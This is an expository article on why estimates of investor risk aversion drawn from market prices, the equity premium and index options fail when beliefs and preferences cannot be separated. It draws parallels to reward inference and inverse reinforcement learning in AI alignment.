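# What failures to infer investor preferences from prices teach about reward inference

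## How prices combine beliefs and preferences, and what reward inference is

Since the 1980s economists have tried to work out from market prices how much investors dislike risk. They reason that what people are willing to pay reveals what they want. But an investor who pays a lot for insurance against a crash may dread the crash or may think one is likely, and she might pay the same price for either reason. An economist who sees only the price has to separate her beliefs from her preferences, and attempts to do so have produced some very odd estimates.

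Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, face a similar problem. In reward inference, they try to infer what an agent wants from how it acts. They too must assume something about how beliefs and preferences together produced the behaviour they see.

### State prices and three kinds of probability

Finance theory begins with a list of the states the world might be in at some future date. A state price is today's price of one dollar paid only if a given state occurs. Claims that pay in only one state do not trade directly, but a trader can often build them by combining securities that do.

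Suppose next year brings either a bust or a boom. A share in the whole market costs 0.96 today and will be worth 0.8 in the bust and 1.2 in the boom. A trader buys two and a half shares for 2.40, using 0.40 of her own money and 2.00 borrowed at zero interest. In the bust, her shares are worth only the 2.00 she owes, and in the boom they are worth 3.00, which leaves her one dollar after she repays the loan. She has therefore paid 0.40 for a dollar that arrives only in the boom, so the state price of the boom is 0.4. Since the interest rate is zero, a dollar that arrives in both states costs a dollar today, so the state price of the bust is 0.6.

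The trader never needed to know how likely the boom was. Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, give the general result that if market prices offer no arbitrage (a trade that can gain and can never lose), there are positive state prices consistent with the price of every security. Beliefs and preferences affect those prices, but nobody has to know either to do the calculation.

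The physical probability of a state is its actual probability. The subjective probability is the one investors assign to it, which may be wrong. The risk-neutral probability, despite its name, is a rescaled price. It equals the state's price divided by the sum of all state prices, so the risk-neutral probabilities add up to one. In the example, the state prices already add up to one, so the risk-neutral probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

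The Minneapolis Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, runs a web page called *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities*. It gives risk-neutral probabilities, which the bank's staff calculate from option prices, for events such as a 20 percent rise in the S&P 500 share index over the coming year. Newcomers easily mistake these numbers for forecasts, but they differ from the output of a statistical model. *Market-Based Expectations as a Tool for Policymakers* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2016) explains that households usually value an extra dollar more in a recession than in good times, so they pay more for claims on bad states than the odds alone would justify. Other economists had treated this effect as a distortion to remove from market forecasts. Feldman and colleagues want policymakers to use the numbers because the effect reflects which losses people mind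 most.

### Why the pricing kernel should fall as wealth rises

Preferences enter through a utility function $U(W)$, which gives the value an investor puts on wealth $W$. Its slope $U'(W)$, the marginal utility, is the value of one extra dollar. The function is concave if that slope falls as wealth rises. An investor with concave utility turns down fair bets, because the dollar she might lose matters more to her than the dollar she might win.

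Risk aversion measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as an investor gets richer. A common choice for that value at wealth $W$ is $U'(W) = W^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the risk aversion. At $\gamma = 1$, which economists call log utility, doubling the investor's wealth halves the value of her next dollar. At $\gamma = 0$, the next dollar is worth the same however rich she is, so she is indifferent to risk. If $\gamma$ is negative, extra dollars become more valuable as she gets richer, so she seeks risk.

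To connect this with prices, economists use a representative investor, an imagined single investor whose choices would produce the observed market prices. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, in *The Pricing Kernel Puzzle*, set out the one-period version. The investor starts with some wealth and spends it on claims to the various states, aiming for the highest expected utility. Write $p_i$ for the probability of state $i$, $q_i$ for its state price and $W_i$ for the wealth she will have there. One more cent spent on state $i$ buys $1/q_i$ cents in that state. She receives them with probability $p_i$, and each is worth $U'(W_i)$ to her, so the cent earns her $p_i U'(W_i)/q_i$. If it earned more in one state than in another she would move money across. At her best plan it therefore earns the same everywhere. Call that common value $\lambda$ and rearrange:

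$$q_i = \frac{p_i \, U'(W_i)}{\lambda}$$

State price equals probability times marginal utility, up to a constant that the interest rate pins down.

An ordinary investor can choose her $W_i$. A representative investor has nobody to trade with and must end up owning everything, so her wealth in each state is whatever the market as a whole is worth there. This is what makes the equation usable, since economists can observe the value of the market. Dividing the state price by the probability gives the pricing kernel, also called the stochastic discount factor:

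$$m_i = \frac{q_i}{p_i} = \frac{U'(W_i)}{\lambda}$$

A risk-averse investor's marginal utility, $U'$, falls as wealth rises, so the kernel should be lower in states where wealth is higher. Estimates from stock-index options appear to contradict this. The same kernel prices every other asset. The finance economist John Cochrane states the principle that an asset's price should be its expected payoff, discounted with the investor's marginal utility.

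The equation has a price on one side and a belief multiplied by a preference on the other. Dybvig and Ross point out that economists can solve it for utilities, which gives preferences, or for probabilities, which gives beliefs. Either way, they have to get the other factor from somewhere else. The probabilities in the equation are the investor's own, since she is the one choosing, but economists commonly use physical probabilities estimated from past returns. In effect, they assume that investors' beliefs are correct, which is known as rational expectations.

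### One set of prices, many possible investors

The bust-and-boom market shows how much depends on the belief. The state prices are 0.6 and 0.4, and the representative investor's wealth is 0.8 in the bust and 1.2 in the boom. The bust claim costs 1.5 times as much as the boom claim. With risk aversion $\gamma$, a dollar in the bust is worth $(1.2/0.8)^\gamma = 1.5^\gamma$ times as much to her as a dollar in the boom. The price equation then requires

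$$\frac{p_{\text{bust}}}{p_{\text{boom}}} = 1.5^{\,1-\gamma}$$

| Belief (bust/boom) | Kernel in bust | Kernel in boom | Implied risk aversion | Return she expects on the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1 | +4.2% |
| 60/40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| about 69/31 | 0.87 | 1.30 | −1 | −3.8% |

An investor who thinks the two states are equally likely must be risk-averse, with log utility, to be consistent with these prices. One who puts the bust at 60 percent sees claims priced exactly at their odds, so she must be indifferent to risk. One who puts it at about 69 percent expects to lose money on the market, so the equation implies that she seeks risk. Every belief that gives both states some chance fits the prices with some value of $\gamma$. For instance, an investor who puts the bust at 40 percent must have a risk aversion of about 2.

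The price equation is a first-order condition, so it finds a point where small changes to an investor's plan make no difference to her expected utility. That point can be a minimum as well as a maximum, and for the risk-seeker it is a minimum. With $\gamma = -1$ her utility is $W^2/2$, and holding the market gives her an expected utility of 0.44. If she spends her whole 0.96 on bust claims, she gets 1.6 in the bust and nothing in the boom, for an expected utility of 0.89. Spending it all on boom claims also gives 0.89. Holding the market is the worst way to invest her money, and she would sell at once. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth raise the same objection to any representative investor whose utility curves upward over some range of wealth. She would want to avoid states that leave her wealth in that range, but by definition she has to hold everything, so prices would have to move until she was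 willing. A negative risk aversion obtained from this equation therefore cannot describe an investor who is content to hold the market.

More realistic models have the same ambiguity between belief and preference. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?*, an online economics lecture, presents a model of bond yields with two factors that change over time. In this model, a risk-averse investor with correct beliefs and a risk-neutral investor with suitably mistaken ones produce the same yield curve. Telling them apart takes more data or more theory. In 2015 work that the lecture describes, Piazzesi and colleagues added data, using surveys of professional forecasters as a record of what investors believed. The forecasters expected the level and slope of the yield curve to persist for longer than statistical estimates implied. After accounting for this, they found that the price investors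 seemed to charge for bearing risk varied less than it had under rational expectations. The method still requires an assumption, though a more modest one, that the people who set bond prices share the beliefs that survey respondents report.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reward inference, an observer watches an agent choose actions in a series of situations, called states. A reward function gives a number for how much the agent gains from each action in each state. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent also has beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Reinforcement learning, a standard way of training AI systems, starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function.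 Computer scientists and economists have developed methods for reward inference largely separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey them in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the agent's preferences produce its choices. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats this model as a function from reward functions to policies. One behavioural model assumes that the agent always chooses the best action. Another assumes that it makes random mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

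Reward inference is appealing partly because people can demonstrate tasks that they can't specify as a reward function. Rawat and Rust repeat an example from earlier work, in which people can show a robot how to clean a table or scramble an egg, but nobody knows exactly what reward function would train it to do either. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans took up the subject because others, most notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had proposed a more ambitious use for inverse reinforcement learning, which was to help powerful AI systems learn human values that nobody can observe directly. Researchers also study related questions about AI systems themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) assesses whether such agents act towards a goal, judged by the agent's own internal beliefs as well as by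 the facts. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI might take in new circumstances when its past behaviour doesn't fully reveal its beliefs about the world.

### Three ways to fail

An observer can fail because the data do not identify the answer, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not single out one answer. In the bust-and-boom market, an economist could record the same two prices every day for a century and still not know which investor she was looking at. Rawat and Rust describe the same difficulty with behaviour, where different combinations of reward and belief lead to the same policy unless further restrictions are imposed. Outside knowledge of either the reward or the belief can reveal the other. They cite a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who could safely assume that a server wants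 to win the game. With some further restrictions, this assumption let them work out what servers believed about where to aim.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the model used for inference and the process that produced the data. It may lead the observer to a single, definite answer that is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know all the relevant facts will conclude that this person wanted a walk. They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed she acted optimally, apart from random error, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for the human tendency to overweight immediate effort never assigned a high probability to that. The optimal model's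 error grew with more days of observation until Alice did the task.

Steinhardt and Evans call lack of identification and misspecification related but distinct problems. In practice, people often replace the first with the second, because they usually resolve a lack of identification by making an assumption, and if the assumption is false, the model is misspecified. In the example, an economist who assumes that investors' beliefs are 50/50 can infer only one value for risk aversion, which is 1. If investors in fact believed 60/40, they were risk-neutral and her estimate is wrong. Her model still fits the prices perfectly, so she can't detect the error from them. Rawat and Rust similarly point out that a model can match the observed policy exactly but infer the wrong reward, and then mispredict what the agent does when its circumstances change.

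The remaining possibility is that no single agent produced the behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points, perhaps 2 percent of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6 percent did while 4 percent went the other way, and we cannot tell which from the polls. Market prices also combine many people's choices. Dybvig and Ross prove that a representative investor exists when investors can trade claims on every state, but they assume that everyone holds the same beliefs. Suppose two investors with log utility each own half of the bust-and-boom market. One thinks the chance of a bust is 40 percent, and at prices of 0.6 and 0.4 she buys 0.32 in the bust and 0.72 in the boom. The other thinks it is 60 percent and buys 0.48 in each, so she bears no risk. Their purchases add up to 0.8 and 1.2, so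 the market clears. An economist who knew that investors had log utility would conclude from the prices that they believed 50/50, although neither of them does.

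## The equity premium: risk aversion estimated from average stock returns

From 1889 to 1978, American shares returned an average of about 7 percent a year after inflation, while short-term debt with almost no risk of default returned less than 1 percent. This gap is called the equity premium. Investors presumably demand it because shares are risky, so its size should indicate how much they dislike risk. But in *The Equity Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1985) found that a standard model with plausible risk aversion could account for about one seventeenth of it.

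Economists have since revised the model, usually by changing its assumptions about either what investors want or what they believe. Several of the revised models fit the average returns, so economists now debate them using other evidence, including surveys of investors' expectations.

### The consumption-based model

The price equation for the bust-and-boom market used the investor's wealth in each state. The consumption-based model uses the growth of her consumption instead, since a dollar matters most to people who have had to cut back.

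Suppose she spends one dollar less this year and buys shares with it. She gives up the marginal utility of a dollar today, $U'(c_t)$. Next year she has $R_{t+1}$ dollars, each worth $U'(c_{t+1})$ to her, and she multiplies that by a factor $\beta$, usually a little below one, because she would rather have things sooner. At her best plan, the loss equals the expected gain. If marginal utility is $c^{-\gamma}$, as before, this gives

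$$E_t[\,m\,R_{t+1}\,] = 1, \qquad m = \beta\left(\frac{c_t}{c_{t+1}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

This is the Euler equation, and $m$ is called the pricing kernel. The equation must hold with the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for every asset she can freely trade. An asset that does badly when consumption falls must therefore have a higher average return, or she would not hold it.

To use the equation, economists again assume rational expectations and replace the investor's expectation $E_t$ with historical averages. Hansen (2013), in *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, points out that under this assumption the investors inside the model know how the economy behaves, while the economist outside it is still trying to find out.

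### Hansen and Singleton's estimates

Hansen and Singleton (1982), in *Generalized Instrumental Variables Estimation of Nonlinear Rational Expectations Models*, showed how to estimate $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the Euler equation without modelling the rest of the economy. If the equation holds, $mR_{t+1}-1$ is a pricing error that averages zero, and nobody can predict it from anything known at time $t$. The economist multiplies this error by variables that investors already knew, such as last month's return and consumption growth, and finds the $\gamma$ and $\beta$ that bring the averages of these products as close to zero as possible. When there are more averages than parameters, she usually cannot make them all zero, and the size of what remains is a test of the model.

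QuantEcon's *Estimating Euler Equations by Generalized Method of Moments* gives the corrected results for monthly data from February 1959 to December 1978. With a broad index of American shares and spending on nondurable goods, the estimates of risk aversion ranged from 0.58 to 1.20, depending on how many past months the test included. The standard errors were about 0.7, too large to tell log utility from indifference to risk. The test did not reject the model either. If the model were true, errors at least this large would occur between 12 and 48 percent of the time.

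The model did much worse when Hansen and Singleton applied it to several stock indexes at once, and the correction to their data made the rejection stronger. In a 1983 paper they showed that better consumption data would probably not have helped. If returns and consumption growth are jointly lognormal, as they assumed, the predictable movements in every asset's log return are $\gamma$ times the predictable movements in consumption growth. These movements cancel when one asset's log return is subtracted from another's, so the difference should be unpredictable whatever the values of $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The data strongly rejected this prediction for multiple stock returns, as QuantEcon's *Stochastic Consumption, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Asset Returns* recounts.

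The single-index estimates also leave the equity premium unexplained. With only one asset, the economist can choose $\beta$ to match its average return, and the estimate of $\gamma$ then depends mostly on how returns move with consumption growth over time. With both shares and riskless debt, the same $\beta$ has to apply to both, so risk aversion has to explain the gap between their average returns.

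### Mehra and Prescott's artificial economy

Mehra and Prescott looked directly at average returns. They built a small artificial economy and checked what equity premium it could produce, rather than estimating risk aversion. Consumption per head in this economy grows by 5.4 percent in a good year and shrinks by 1.8 percent in a bad one, and each year has a 43 percent chance of being the same kind as the one before. These numbers match U.S. data from 1889 to 1978, when consumption growth averaged 1.8 percent a year, had a standard deviation of 3.6 percent, and tended slightly to reverse from one year to the next. A share in this economy is a claim on everything it produces.

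They then tried values of risk aversion up to 10 and of $\beta$ up to 1, and kept the combinations that gave a riskless interest rate between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium from these combinations was 0.35 percent, while the actual premium averaged 6.18 percent.

The average premium is uncertain, since the premium was close to zero in the decade from 1929 and above 18 percent in the decade from 1949. But the standard error of the average is 1.76 points, so even a true premium two standard errors lower would be about 2.7 percent. Mehra and Prescott also tried changing the model to raise the premium it predicted. Making extreme years rarer but larger raised the maximum to 0.39 percent. Real shareholders bear more risk than the owners of a whole economy would, because a firm pays its workers and lenders first, but allowing for this added less than a tenth of a point.

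Better data may make the puzzle worse. *The Equity Premium: A Deeper Puzzle* argues that the usual consumption figures from before 1930 understate how persistent growth was. With corrected figures, the serial correlation of growth is 0.32 instead of −0.14, and the same class of models produces a negative premium at reasonable levels of risk aversion. This happens because, when high growth tends to last, good news makes people expect to be richer and so less willing to save. If $\gamma$ is above 1, this can lower share prices enough that shares lose value in good times and act as insurance.

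### How much risk aversion the premium requires

Hansen and Jagannathan published a bound in 1991, extending earlier work by Shiller, that shows the problem without any artificial economy. Let $R^e$ be the excess return, meaning the return on shares minus the riskless return. The Euler equation holds for both, so subtracting one from the other gives $E[mR^e]=0$. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives

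$$\frac{E[R^e]}{\sigma(R^e)} = -\rho\,\frac{\sigma(m)}{E[m]} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma(m)}{E[m]}$$

The inequality holds because a correlation cannot be lower than −1. The left-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, the premium divided by its volatility. With power utility, the right-hand side is roughly $\gamma$ times the standard deviation of consumption growth.

Mehra and Prescott's figures give a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, or about 0.4. In their data, the standard deviation of consumption growth was 1 percent in each of the two decades from 1949 to 1968. At that volatility, risk aversion has to be at least 0.4/0.01, or 40. Over the full ninety years, the standard deviation was 3.6 percent, which lowers the minimum to about 11.

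Both figures assume that share returns and consumption growth are perfectly correlated. If their correlation were 0.5, the required risk aversion would double. Models like Mehra and Prescott's need a risk aversion of around 50 to match actual returns, and the economist Fischer Black constructed an example for Mehra and Prescott with a value of 55.

A person with a risk aversion of 2 would pay 4 percent of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that raises or lowers her wealth by 20 percent. With a risk aversion of 11, she would pay about 14 percent, and with 40, nearly 19 percent, almost as much as she could lose.

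Few people seem to be that risk averse. Mehra and Prescott list earlier estimates of risk aversion of about 2 from individuals' portfolios, between 1 and 2 from farmers' behaviour, and 1.5 from lifetime saving. They accept that each study is open to challenge, but use them together to justify their ceiling of 10. Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth also judge the calibrated values much too high compared with survey estimates.

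An economist could still decide that people are much more averse to risk than anyone thought. She would then have trouble with the interest rate. In the power-utility model with lognormal growth, the riskless rate is approximately

$$r \approx \delta + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\sigma_c^2$$

where $\delta$ is the investor's impatience ($-\log\beta$), $g$ is average consumption growth and $\sigma_c$ its standard deviation. The middle term is there because people who expect to be richer want to borrow against the future, and the more sharply marginal utility falls, the higher the rate that will stop them. The last term reflects saving as a precaution. With no impatience at all, a risk aversion of 10 and Mehra and Prescott's consumption figures, the rate comes out at about 11.5 percent. The actual rate averaged 0.8 percent. Even at a risk aversion of 2, Mehra and Prescott's model gave at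 least 3.7 percent, and they suggested that the low riskless rate might be the real puzzle. Economists now call it the risk-free rate puzzle.

When risk aversion is high enough, the precautionary term brings the interest rate back down. With the same consumption figures, the rate returns to 1 percent at a risk aversion of about 27. But at that value, a change of one percentage point in expected growth would move the interest rate by 27 points, far more than it actually moves.

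### Repairs that change the preference or the belief

In power utility, $\gamma$ measures both how much an investor dislikes risk and how much she dislikes consuming more in one year than in another. Most repairs to the model either measure these two dislikes separately or change the risks she thinks she faces.

Habit models change the preference by having people judge their consumption against a standard of living they have grown used to. In Campbell and Cochrane's 1999 model, that standard adjusts slowly to what everyone has been consuming. Someone who consumes 100 and is used to 94 loses half of her margin over that standard if her consumption falls by 3 percent. Her effective risk aversion is $\gamma$ divided by the margin as a share of consumption. Campbell and Cochrane set $\gamma$ at 2 and the normal margin at just under 6 percent, so effective risk aversion is about 35 in normal times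 and higher in recessions. They also chose a habit adjustment rule that keeps the interest rate constant. Their investors are therefore about as averse to risk as the bound requires, without implying absurd interest rates.

In Bansal and Yaron's 2004 long-run-risk model, investors have recursive utility, which has separate parameters for risk aversion and for willingness to shift consumption over time. Bansal and Yaron set risk aversion to 10 and assumed that consumption growth contains a small component that changes very slowly, so bad news lowers expected growth for years. Investors fear such news and want a premium for holding shares, which fall when it arrives. Persistent growth made the puzzle worse under power utility, but it helps here because investors are willing enough to shift consumption over time that share prices rise on good news.

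Monthly consumption data are so noisy that economists can hardly detect the slow component, yet the model assumes that investors know all about it. Hansen points out more generally that a researcher who assumes rational expectations must specify what investors know, and that it is often unclear what to assume.

Disaster models keep power utility but change the assumed risks. Rietz proposed one in 1988, adding a rare, depression-like state to Mehra and Prescott's economy. In a simple example, consumption is steady except for a 2 percent chance each year that it falls by 40 percent and shares do 40 percent worse than riskless debt. An investor with a risk aversion of 4 values a dollar in the disaster at $0.6^{-4}$, or 7.7 times its normal value. She will hold shares only if they offer an average premium of at least 5.4 percent.

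If the chance of disaster is 1 percent a year, the premium is only 2.7 percent. The premium therefore depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to measure. Even if the true chance were 2 percent a year, there would be a 16 percent chance of seeing no disaster in ninety years.

All of these models can be tuned to produce a large premium and a low riskless rate, so we can't use the two averages to choose between them. Index options provide separate evidence against the habit and long-run-risk models.

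Mehra and Prescott themselves doubted a different assumption, that people can insure one another against individual misfortunes. If they cannot, one household's consumption may swing widely while the national average barely moves. *Asset Pricing With Heterogeneous Consumers and Limited Participation* calculates the kernel for individual American households and then averages it. For 1982 to 1996, this kernel is consistent with the equity premium at low and plausible levels of risk aversion, while a kernel calculated from average consumption is not. This explanation doesn't require unusual preferences or beliefs, but it drops the assumption of a representative investor who consumes the national average.

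### Mistaken beliefs that look like risk aversion

All of the calculations so far have assumed that investors know the true odds. A rough version of Mehra and Prescott's data shows how much that matters. Suppose that there are only two kinds of year, and that they are equally common. In a good year consumption grows by 5.4 percent and shares beat riskless debt by 22.9 percentage points. In a bad year consumption falls by 1.8 percent and shares do worse than riskless debt by 10.5 points. These figures match the average and standard deviation of both series. The Euler equation then gives the risk aversion that would make an investor content with her shares, for each belief she might hold about the chance of a bad year:

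| Chance she gives a bad year | Premium she expects | Risk aversion that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the true chance) | 6.2% | 11.0 |
| 55% | 4.5% | 8.2 |
| 60% | 2.8% | 5.3 |
| 65% | 1.2% | 2.3 |
| about 69% | 0% | 0 |

An investor who puts the chance of a bad year at 65 percent needs only the level of risk aversion that economists find in farmers to demand the observed equity premium. An economist who assumes the investor knows the true odds will estimate her risk aversion at 11. Hansen likewise describes how investors whose beliefs depart from the underlying model can behave as if they were extremely risk-averse.

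Ninety years of data do not firmly rule out milder pessimism. If bad years occur half the time, their share of a ninety-year record has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a belief that they occur 60 percent of the time is less than two standard errors away. That belief would still halve the risk aversion needed to explain the equity premium.

Changes in belief can also look like changes in risk aversion. Suppose the investor's risk aversion is always 5.3 and the gap between share returns in good and bad years stays the same. In gloomy times she puts the chance of a bad year at 60 percent, and she will hold shares only if their prices fall enough to raise the true premium to 6.2 percent. In calm times she correctly puts the chance at 50 percent, and a true premium of 3.1 percent is enough. An economist who assumes her beliefs are always correct will find that the investor's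 risk aversion doubles in gloomy times, much as the habit model predicts.

A QuantEcon lecture gives the general form of this error for its model of bond yields. The economist's estimate of the price of risk is the sum of the price investors actually charge and the distortion in their beliefs. In the lecture's made-up example, the distortion accounts for 5.5 of an estimated coefficient of 6 on one source of risk.

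Investors who act on pessimistic odds may not be making a mistake. Hansen distinguishes three things: risk, where people know the odds; ambiguity about which of several models is right; and the worry that all of the models are wrong. QuantEcon's lecture describes an investor who shares the economist's model but doubts it. She considers every alternative statistically close to it and makes plans that would be good enough even if the worst one were true. She therefore chooses as if she believed the worst case, although she doesn't.

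### What investors say they expect

Surveys can help distinguish these models by asking investors what returns they expect. In a recession, the investor in the habit model knows shares offer an unusually large premium but is too risk-averse to buy more. The investor whose beliefs change expects a premium of 2.8 percent in gloomy times and 3.1 percent in calm ones, so she doesn't think shares have become a bargain.

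In *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (2014), Greenwood and Shleifer compared six surveys of investors' expectations taken between 1963 and 2011. The surveys agreed closely. Respondents expected high returns after the market had risen and when share prices were high, which is when statistical models forecast low returns. This pattern is hard to reconcile with any model in which prices are low because investors rationally demand a high return, including versions of the long-run-risk and disaster models in which risk changes over time.

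Defenders of rational expectations, Cochrane among them, have replied that people may answer a different question from the one economists mean to ask. When asked what return she expects, someone who dreads bad outcomes may give them extra weight, and so report something closer to a risk-neutral expectation. This would explain why her answer doesn't rise when the premium does. Economists can check this explanation, because under risk-neutral probabilities every asset has the same expected return as riskless debt, as the market did in the bust-and-boom example. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2021), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, tested whether survey answers behave this way and rejected that hypothesis.

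Another reply is that the survey answers are mostly noise and that people do not act on them. But six surveys would not agree if the answers were pure noise, and Greenwood and Shleifer also found that investors put more money into equity mutual funds when the surveys were optimistic. The evidence on individuals is more mixed. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio and colleagues (2021) surveyed wealthy clients of the fund manager Vanguard and matched the answers to their accounts. Clients who expected higher returns held more shares, but only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio for each extra percentage point of expected return. By the textbook formula, an investor with a risk aversion of 4 who faces a volatility of 20 percent would add about 6 points. The response was stronger among clients who paid more attention and were more confident in their answers.

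Giglio and colleagues also found that clients who thought a disaster more probable expected lower returns, and that a client's expected return fell when her estimate of that probability rose. In a disaster model with a single representative investor, greater danger should instead push prices down until the expected return is higher. One could reply that these clients take prices as given, so a client who becomes more worried than the market should expect to earn less.

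The results depend on whose beliefs a survey measures. Dahlquist and Ibert (2024), in *Equity Return Expectations and Portfolios*, collected the published forecasts of large asset managers. Unlike the households, the managers expected a higher premium when share prices were low relative to fundamentals, as the rational models predict. If professionals like these set prices, Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys are much weaker evidence against the habit model and others like it than they seem.

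### Bounding beliefs

In *Robust Identification of Investor Beliefs* (2020), Chen, Hansen and Hansen choose a model of investors' preferences and ask which beliefs would make it consistent with the returns. They don't assume that investors' beliefs are correct or use surveys to measure them. They represent a belief as a reweighting of the historical record, with some kinds of year counting for more than their actual frequency and others for less. The reweighted record must satisfy the Euler equation.

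In the table above, only one belief fits each level of risk aversion, because there are only two kinds of year. With many kinds of year and a few assets, many beliefs fit. Chen, Hansen and Hansen measure how far each belief is from the actual record using a statistical divergence, such as relative entropy, which is small when the two would be hard to tell apart from data. They find the smallest divergence at which a belief can satisfy the Euler equation, then consider all the beliefs that satisfy it with a divergence up to some chosen limit. For any quantity of interest, such as the consumption growth investors expect, they report the lowest and highest values within this set.

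The result is a range of beliefs investors could hold, given the preferences the economist assumes. Even sparse survey answers can narrow this range, because she can discard any reweighting that conflicts with them. The range still depends on her choice of preferences and on how far she allows beliefs to depart from the record. The method also cannot establish why beliefs depart from the record, since a mistaken investor and a cautious one who doubts her own model may both act on the same pessimistic odds.

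## Index options: estimates that make investors look risk-seeking

The equity premium is a single average, so it can determine at most one value of risk aversion. Options on a share index provide more detail because traders price small and large falls and rises separately. In the late 1990s economists began using those prices to estimate risk aversion at each level of the market. Some estimates for the years after the stock market crash of October 1987 were negative in the middle of the range, where most monthly returns lie.

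### From option prices to the pricing kernel

A call option on an index pays the amount by which the index ends above a fixed level, the strike price, and nothing if it ends below. Calls with the same expiry date trade at many strikes, and a trader can combine them into a claim that pays only if the index ends near a chosen level.

Suppose the index can end the month only at multiples of 5, and calls with strikes of 95, 100 and 105 cost 5.40, 2.00 and 0.40. A trader buys one call at 95, sells two at 100 and buys one at 105, for a total cost of 1.80. If the index ends at 95 or lower, all the calls expire worthless. If it ends at 105 or higher, her gains and losses cancel. If it ends at 100, she receives 5 dollars. The state price of that outcome, which is the price of one dollar paid only if the index ends at 100, is therefore 1.80 / 5 = 0.36.

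In 1978 Breeden and Litzenberger worked out what happens as the gap between strikes shrinks to nothing. The cost of the trader's portfolio becomes the second derivative of the call price $C$ with respect to the strike $K$. Multiplying by $R_f$, which is one plus the riskless interest rate, gives the risk-neutral probability density:

$$P(K) = R_f\,\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial K^2}$$

Second derivatives magnify small errors in the prices. If the middle call's quoted price is 0.05 too low, the estimated state price rises by 0.02. With strikes one point apart, the same error would raise it by 0.10, more than the state price itself, which would be about 0.07. Economists therefore smooth the data first. They convert each option price into an implied volatility, the volatility at which the standard Black–Scholes formula would give that price. They draw a smooth curve through the implied volatilities,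 convert the curve back into call prices at closely spaced strikes, and differentiate twice. According to Cuesdeanu and Jackwerth, most versions of this method give fairly similar results when there are more than ten strikes.

Economists have to estimate physical probabilities separately, usually from past returns. The simplest method takes several years of returns, each over a period as long as the option's life, and smooths their histogram into a density. Another fits a GARCH model, in which volatility changes from day to day in response to recent returns. The estimated pricing kernel is the risk-neutral density divided by the physical density and by $R_f$. Because the risk-neutral density reflects traders' current beliefs and fears, while the physical density usually describes the past, the ratio measures investors' preferences only if they expect the coming month to resemble the economist's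 sample.

### Jackwerth's estimates

In Jackwerth (1997), in *Recovering Risk Aversion from Option Prices and Realized Returns*, $Q$ is the density that investors believe in and $P$ is the risk-neutral density, which reverses the small letters used for the bust-and-boom market. The ratio $P/Q$ is proportional to marginal utility $U'$. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to wealth removes the unknown constant and leaves

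$$-\frac{U''}{U'} = \frac{Q'}{Q} - \frac{P'}{P}$$

The left-hand side is absolute risk aversion. With power utility it equals $\gamma/W$, so it is close to $\gamma$ when wealth is near 1. Suppose that between a wealth of 0.98 and 0.99 the physical density rises by 6 percent and the risk-neutral density by 10 percent. Risk aversion there is about (0.06 − 0.10)/0.01, or −4. The calculation requires the two densities only near the wealth level being studied, so an economist can ignore extreme outcomes, where data are scarce.

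Jackwerth used S&P 500 options with 30 days to expiration, on 116 days between April 1986 and December 1995. For each day, he took the 30-day returns from the previous four years, about 48 of them, and smoothed them into a density. He kept only the density's shape. He set its average to the riskless rate plus 8 percent a year, because the historical average is a poor guide to what investors expect, and its standard deviation to that of the risk-neutral density. To see how much chance might affect the results, he randomly resampled the returns and option quotes 100 times and recalculated the estimates.

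Before the crash, estimated risk aversion was positive and fell as wealth rose, much as in textbook models. From October 1988 onwards, it was negative for wealth between about 0.96 and 1.01, where 1 is the forward price of the index (the price agreed today for delivery when the option expires), and it increased with wealth above 0.99. Both features became more pronounced over time, and the 95 percent error bounds were surprisingly tight.

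The change came from the option prices. Before the crash, the physical density $P$ and the risk-neutral density $Q$ were both roughly lognormal, with $P$ slightly to the right. Afterwards $P$ kept its shape, but $Q$ grew a long left tail and a sharper peak, which often lay to the right of the peak of $P$. Where this happens, $P$ is already falling between the two peaks while $Q$ is still rising, so the formula gives a negative number.

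Most of Jackwerth's choices had little effect on the estimates. He tried windows of two and ten years, half and double the amount of smoothing, and the historical averages and volatilities without adjustment. Assuming a risk premium of 5 or 10 percent shifted the estimates only slightly. Risk aversion became non-negative everywhere only when he assumed a premium of more than 25 percent a year. A premium that large moves the physical density so far to the right that it is still rising where the risk-neutral density peaks.

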